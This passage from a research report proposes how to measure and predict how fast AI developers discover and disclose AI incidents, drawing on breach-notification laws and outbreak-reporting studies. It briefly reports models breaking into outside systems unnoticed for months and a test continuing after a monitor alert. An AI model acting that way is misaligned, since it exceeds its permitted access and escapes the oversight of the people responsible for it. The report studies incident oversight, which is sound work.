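| UK businesses, year to March 2018 | The EU's 72-hour limit did not apply yet | Mean of 21 days from identification |
| Companies filing with the US securities regulator, first months of a new rule | 4 business days after judging the incident material | Half of filings within 4 business days of the attack |

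This table does not show that shorter deadlines cause faster reports. The rules cover different kinds of data and recipients. The UK businesses were faster than the American ones even without a 72-hour limit, and the securities filings include only incidents that companies chose to report under the new heading. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) found that companies still disclosed about two thirds of cyber incidents under other headings after the rule took effect.

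A better test would follow one jurisdiction through a change in its deadline. Maine introduced a 30-day limit in September 2019, but the Maine data that Avanzi and colleagues used end with breaches from July 2020, which leaves less than a year to study. California is more promising because it replaced its vague standard with a 30-day limit in 2025, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026), while most states still don't specify a number of days. Researchers could compare how delays changed in California and in those states over the same period.

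Notification laws seem to increase the number of reports. When Australia made notification compulsory, reports rose by 712% from the previous year, when the scheme was voluntary (Avanzi et al.). The laws may also reduce harm. Kesari (2024) compared US states that adopted different rules at different times with weighted combinations of other states. Laws that required companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws that required notice only to consumers had little effect. This suggests that it matters who receives a report, but the study doesn't measure how quickly reports arrive.

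Deadlines can also lead companies to misstate when they discovered an incident. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined 250 cyber incidents from 2010 to 2021. They couldn't observe when managers learned of an incident, so they looked at when insiders sold shares. Insider sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the official discovery date, and rose more than at similar companies without an incident. About 24% of the incidents had such extra sales, which suggests that some managers already knew. The signs of misdating were stronger when companies were under pressure to meet a deadline, and weaker when they had strong internal controls or faced a high risk of lawsuits.

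A new deadline can therefore shorten the measured delay even if nobody is notified sooner. Suppose a breach happens on 1 January, and the company notices it on 21 January and notifies customers on 6 March. Under a 30-day limit, the company could record the discovery date as 4 February and still notify customers on 6 March. The recorded delay after discovery would fall from 44 days to 30, but the total time from breach to notification would still be 64 days. Anyone testing whether a deadline works should check whether that total falls.

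### Predictors for developers

Each predictor from the outbreak research has a counterpart that researchers could measure at AI developers today, although some measurements would require the developers' cooperation.

| Outbreak predictor | Indicator for a developer | Expected effect | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance capacity | Share of model runs, including internal tests, that a monitor checks; how long the developer keeps logs | Faster discovery | Moderate |
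| Informal sources | Outside testers who may publish what they find; whether the incident left traces that outsiders could see | Faster disclosure | Moderate |
| Press freedom | Staff contracts that allow reports to outsiders; an anonymous internal channel | Faster disclosure and more honest discovery dates | Weak |
| Fear of trade bans | Revenue that depends on a few large contracts; exposure to lawsuits; listed shares | Slower disclosure, unless hiding costs more | Weak |
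| Staff workload | Open incidents per investigator | Slower confirmation and reporting | Moderate |

Monitoring is the best-supported predictor of how quickly a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI's automatic monitor detected the September incident within minutes, while Anthropic's April break-in went unnoticed for about three months. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June.

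The comparison with surveillance capacity is weakest when only the developer can see an incident. Many doctors can examine the patients in an outbreak, so even a country with poor surveillance eventually notices a large one. When a model breaks a rule in a closed test, the only evidence may be a transcript. If nobody reads it, the incident will be missing from the developer's record and won't count as a slow report.

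Outsiders matter because companies rarely report their own incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator. The companies reported fewer than 2% of them, though the study apparently counted only reports in securities filings. Outsiders can see some of a developer's incidents and not others, so it's best to record whether they can see each one. Even affected organisations can miss an incident, as happened at two of those that Anthropic's models broke into.

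Financial exposure could speed up or slow down reporting, as it can for governments. A large government contract mostly raises the loss from announcing an incident, while the risk of a lawsuit over concealment raises the penalty for hiding it. Lin and She's finding that the risk of lawsuits discourages misdating is consistent with this. A single score for "financial exposure" would therefore probably mix two opposite effects.

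Developers may be slowest to report harms that have no obvious cost to them. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings mentioned the type of risk behind each incident. The filings did so for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. This evidence is indirect, because it measures which risks companies describe to investors rather than how quickly they report incidents.

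European countries took about twice as long to report bird flu when they had many recent outbreaks, which is the main evidence that workload affects reporting speed. AI developers can search transcripts with software, so a heavy caseload may slow them less when they are finding incidents than when staff have to confirm what happened and contact the people affected.

### Predictors for jurisdictions

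A jurisdiction can require developers to monitor their models and keep logs, but it can do little else to make them notice incidents. It mostly influences what happens after a developer has discovered one.

| Outbreak predictor | Indicator for a jurisdiction | Expected effect | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for countries that report | Legal protection or technical help for developers that report promptly | More reports, and perhaps faster ones | Moderate for number, weak for speed |
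| WHO's power to publish | An authority that can publish without the developer's consent and has done so | Faster notification | Weak |
| Press freedom | A press freedom score; legal protection for staff who report dangerous AI incidents | Faster disclosure | Weak |
| Surveillance capacity | Technical staff at a public testing body; rules on keeping logs | Faster discovery | Weak |
| Treaty deadlines | Time allowed, and what starts the clock | Faster notification after discovery | Weak |

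*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes protecting companies from liability when they report AI incidents in good faith, and giving them access to anonymised lessons from other companies. Legal protection is a weaker incentive than the vaccine that African countries received for reporting meningitis, because a developer that expects to keep an incident secret doesn't expect to be penalised for it. Countries with an epidemic needed the vaccine even if nobody else knew about the outbreak. Technical help, such as tracing which outside systems a model entered, would be more like the vaccine.

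As with WHO, the power to publish helps only if the authority learns of the incident. An AI authority might depend almost entirely on developers to tell it about incidents, and the threat of publication could then discourage them from reporting. The power is most likely to help if the authority can also learn of incidents through outside testing or protected whistleblowers.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, accepting anonymous tips and protecting people from retaliation. Financial incentives played a role in 27% of its cases, although they were rarely available, and 13% of the whistleblowers received death threats. But all 30 cases involve people who spoke up, so they can't show whether protection leads to more or earlier reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing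 protections usually apply only if the whistleblower reports on a suitable topic and follows set procedures. A useful indicator is therefore whether the law protects an employee who reports a dangerous incident that broke no law.

The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter as much as the deadline's length. India requires organisations to report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them, even if they haven't yet confirmed what happened, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). They must also synchronise their system clocks and keep logs for 180 days, so the authority can later check when they noticed an incident. But 180 days may be too short for AI incidents. Anthropic discovered its January break-in 182 to 242 days after it happened, and a developer that kept logs for only 180 days would have deleted the evidence by then.

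Jurisdictions are hard to compare because one incident can fall under several laws. From January 2027, a developer may have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. Once it has written the report for New York, it has little reason to wait 12 more days before sending it to California. New York's law would speed up reporting in both states, and anyone comparing the two could wrongly conclude that the deadline had no effect. Comparing the same developers before and after January 2027 would avoid this problem.

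The effect of press freedom is even harder to test. Outbreak researchers had well over a hundred countries to compare. If most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, any difference in reporting speed between the two countries could come from the press, the law, the companies or what the public can find out.

### How to test the predictions

The test needs a register with the same dates as for the seven incidents of 2026, plus the day someone who could stop the system learned of the incident. It should also record who discovered each incident, whether outsiders could have seen it, any cause it shares with other incidents, and the source of each date.

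The register should include incidents based on what happened, not on the legal category under which a company reported them. Otherwise, a new law would make incidents seem new when only their category had changed. Missing dates will be a problem, because public databases gave a start date for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

Researchers should record predictors, such as how good a developer's monitoring is, before incidents happen, for instance every January and July. Developers often improve their monitoring after a bad incident. If researchers measured it only afterwards, they would match a slow discovery with the good monitoring it prompted, and monitoring would look useless.

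A Cox model can then estimate how each predictor changes the daily chance of discovery or disclosure:

*h*ᵢⱼ(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the predictor for incident *j* at developer *i*, and *u*ᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers. Internal tests and public products should have separate baselines *h*₀(*t*), because outsiders can see much more of what a public product does. Researchers should fit one model for the time from act to discovery and another for the time from discovery to disclosure. If an authority knows of an incident but the public doesn't, researchers should include it in the second model as a censored observation.

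The sample-size formula used for press freedom assumes two groups of equal size. CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* gives the general version, Schoenfeld's formula. With the same 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio HR at the 5% level, it is

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)(ln HR)²]

*d* is the number of incidents that reached the end point, such as public disclosure, and *p* is the share of incidents in one of the two groups. With equal groups, *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/4, so the formula becomes 4(1.96 + 0.84)²/(ln HR)².

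| Hazard ratio | Incidents needed, equal groups | Incidents needed, one fifth in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 102 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 299 |

These are minimum numbers because predictors tend to be correlated. For example, a developer with good monitoring may also invite more outside testers. Stata's *power cox* can adjust the calculation for this. If the other predictors explain half of the variation in monitoring, the number of incidents needed rises from 66 to 131.

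The small number of developers is a more serious limit. Suppose that *k* developers have *m* incidents each, and that lasting differences between developers account for a share *ρ* of the variation in delays. For a predictor that is the same for all of a developer's incidents, the data are worth roughly

*km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent incidents. However large *m* becomes, this never exceeds *k*/*ρ*. With six developers and a *ρ* of 0.1, the limit is 60, so no number of incidents would be enough to reliably detect a hazard ratio of 2. With ten developers it would take about 180 incidents.

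Researchers can partly avoid this limit by studying differences within each developer. If a company extends its monitoring to internal tests in March, they can compare how quickly it reported incidents before and after the change, ideally alongside companies that didn't change their monitoring. They can also compare incidents at the same company that outsiders could see with those that outsiders couldn't. This second comparison requires no policy change, so it is probably the best place to start.

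### What would count as a failed prediction

Researchers should decide in advance what result would prove them wrong. For predictors that should speed reporting, one reasonable rule is to predict a hazard ratio of at least 1.5. The prediction fails if the whole 95% interval lies below 1.5. If the interval includes both 1 and 1.5, the result is inconclusive. For predictors that should slow reporting, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and the prediction fails if the whole interval lies above it.

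This rule needs a large register. If a predictor has no effect and the groups are equal in size, 191 incidents would typically give an interval from about 0.75 to 1.33, and the prediction would clearly fail. With 66 incidents, the interval would run from about 0.62 to 1.62, and the prediction would not fail even though it was wrong.

A predictor should also affect the right stage:

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
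|---|---|
| Monitoring speeds discovery | Well-monitored developers are faster only after discovery |
| Outside witnesses speed disclosure | Incidents that outsiders could see take as long to disclose after discovery as hidden ones |
| Fear of losses slows disclosure | Exposed developers are slower only before discovery |
| Heavy workload slows reporting | Delays are no longer when a developer has many open incidents |
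| Legal protection or help brings faster reports | Notification is no faster two years later than in places without it |
| A power to publish speeds notification | Developers notify no sooner after the authority gains the power |
| Deadlines speed notification | The time after the recorded discovery falls, but the total time from the act does not |

### Why a ranking could punish the developers that look hardest

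The incidents of 2026 show how ranking developers by delay could mislead. The median total delay was 5 days for the three OpenAI incidents and 91 to 120 days for the three that Anthropic reported about itself. But Anthropic's two slowest cases are known only because it searched its old transcripts. Without that search, Anthropic would look faster.

The order also depends on whether we measure the time to notice an incident or the time to publish it, which a single score doesn't show. A developer can be slow to notice an incident but quick to publish it, as Anthropic was with its April break-in, or the reverse.

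If customers or regulators rewarded a short total delay, the easiest way for a developer to rank higher would be to stop searching old logs. Ranking developers only on the time after discovery would remove that incentive but encourage them to record later discovery dates. Publishers of these figures should therefore show each stage separately, list old incidents that developers found through their own searches, and state how many runs each developer searched and how far back it looked. They should list a developer that has neither searched for incidents nor reported any as "unknown" rather than rank it first.
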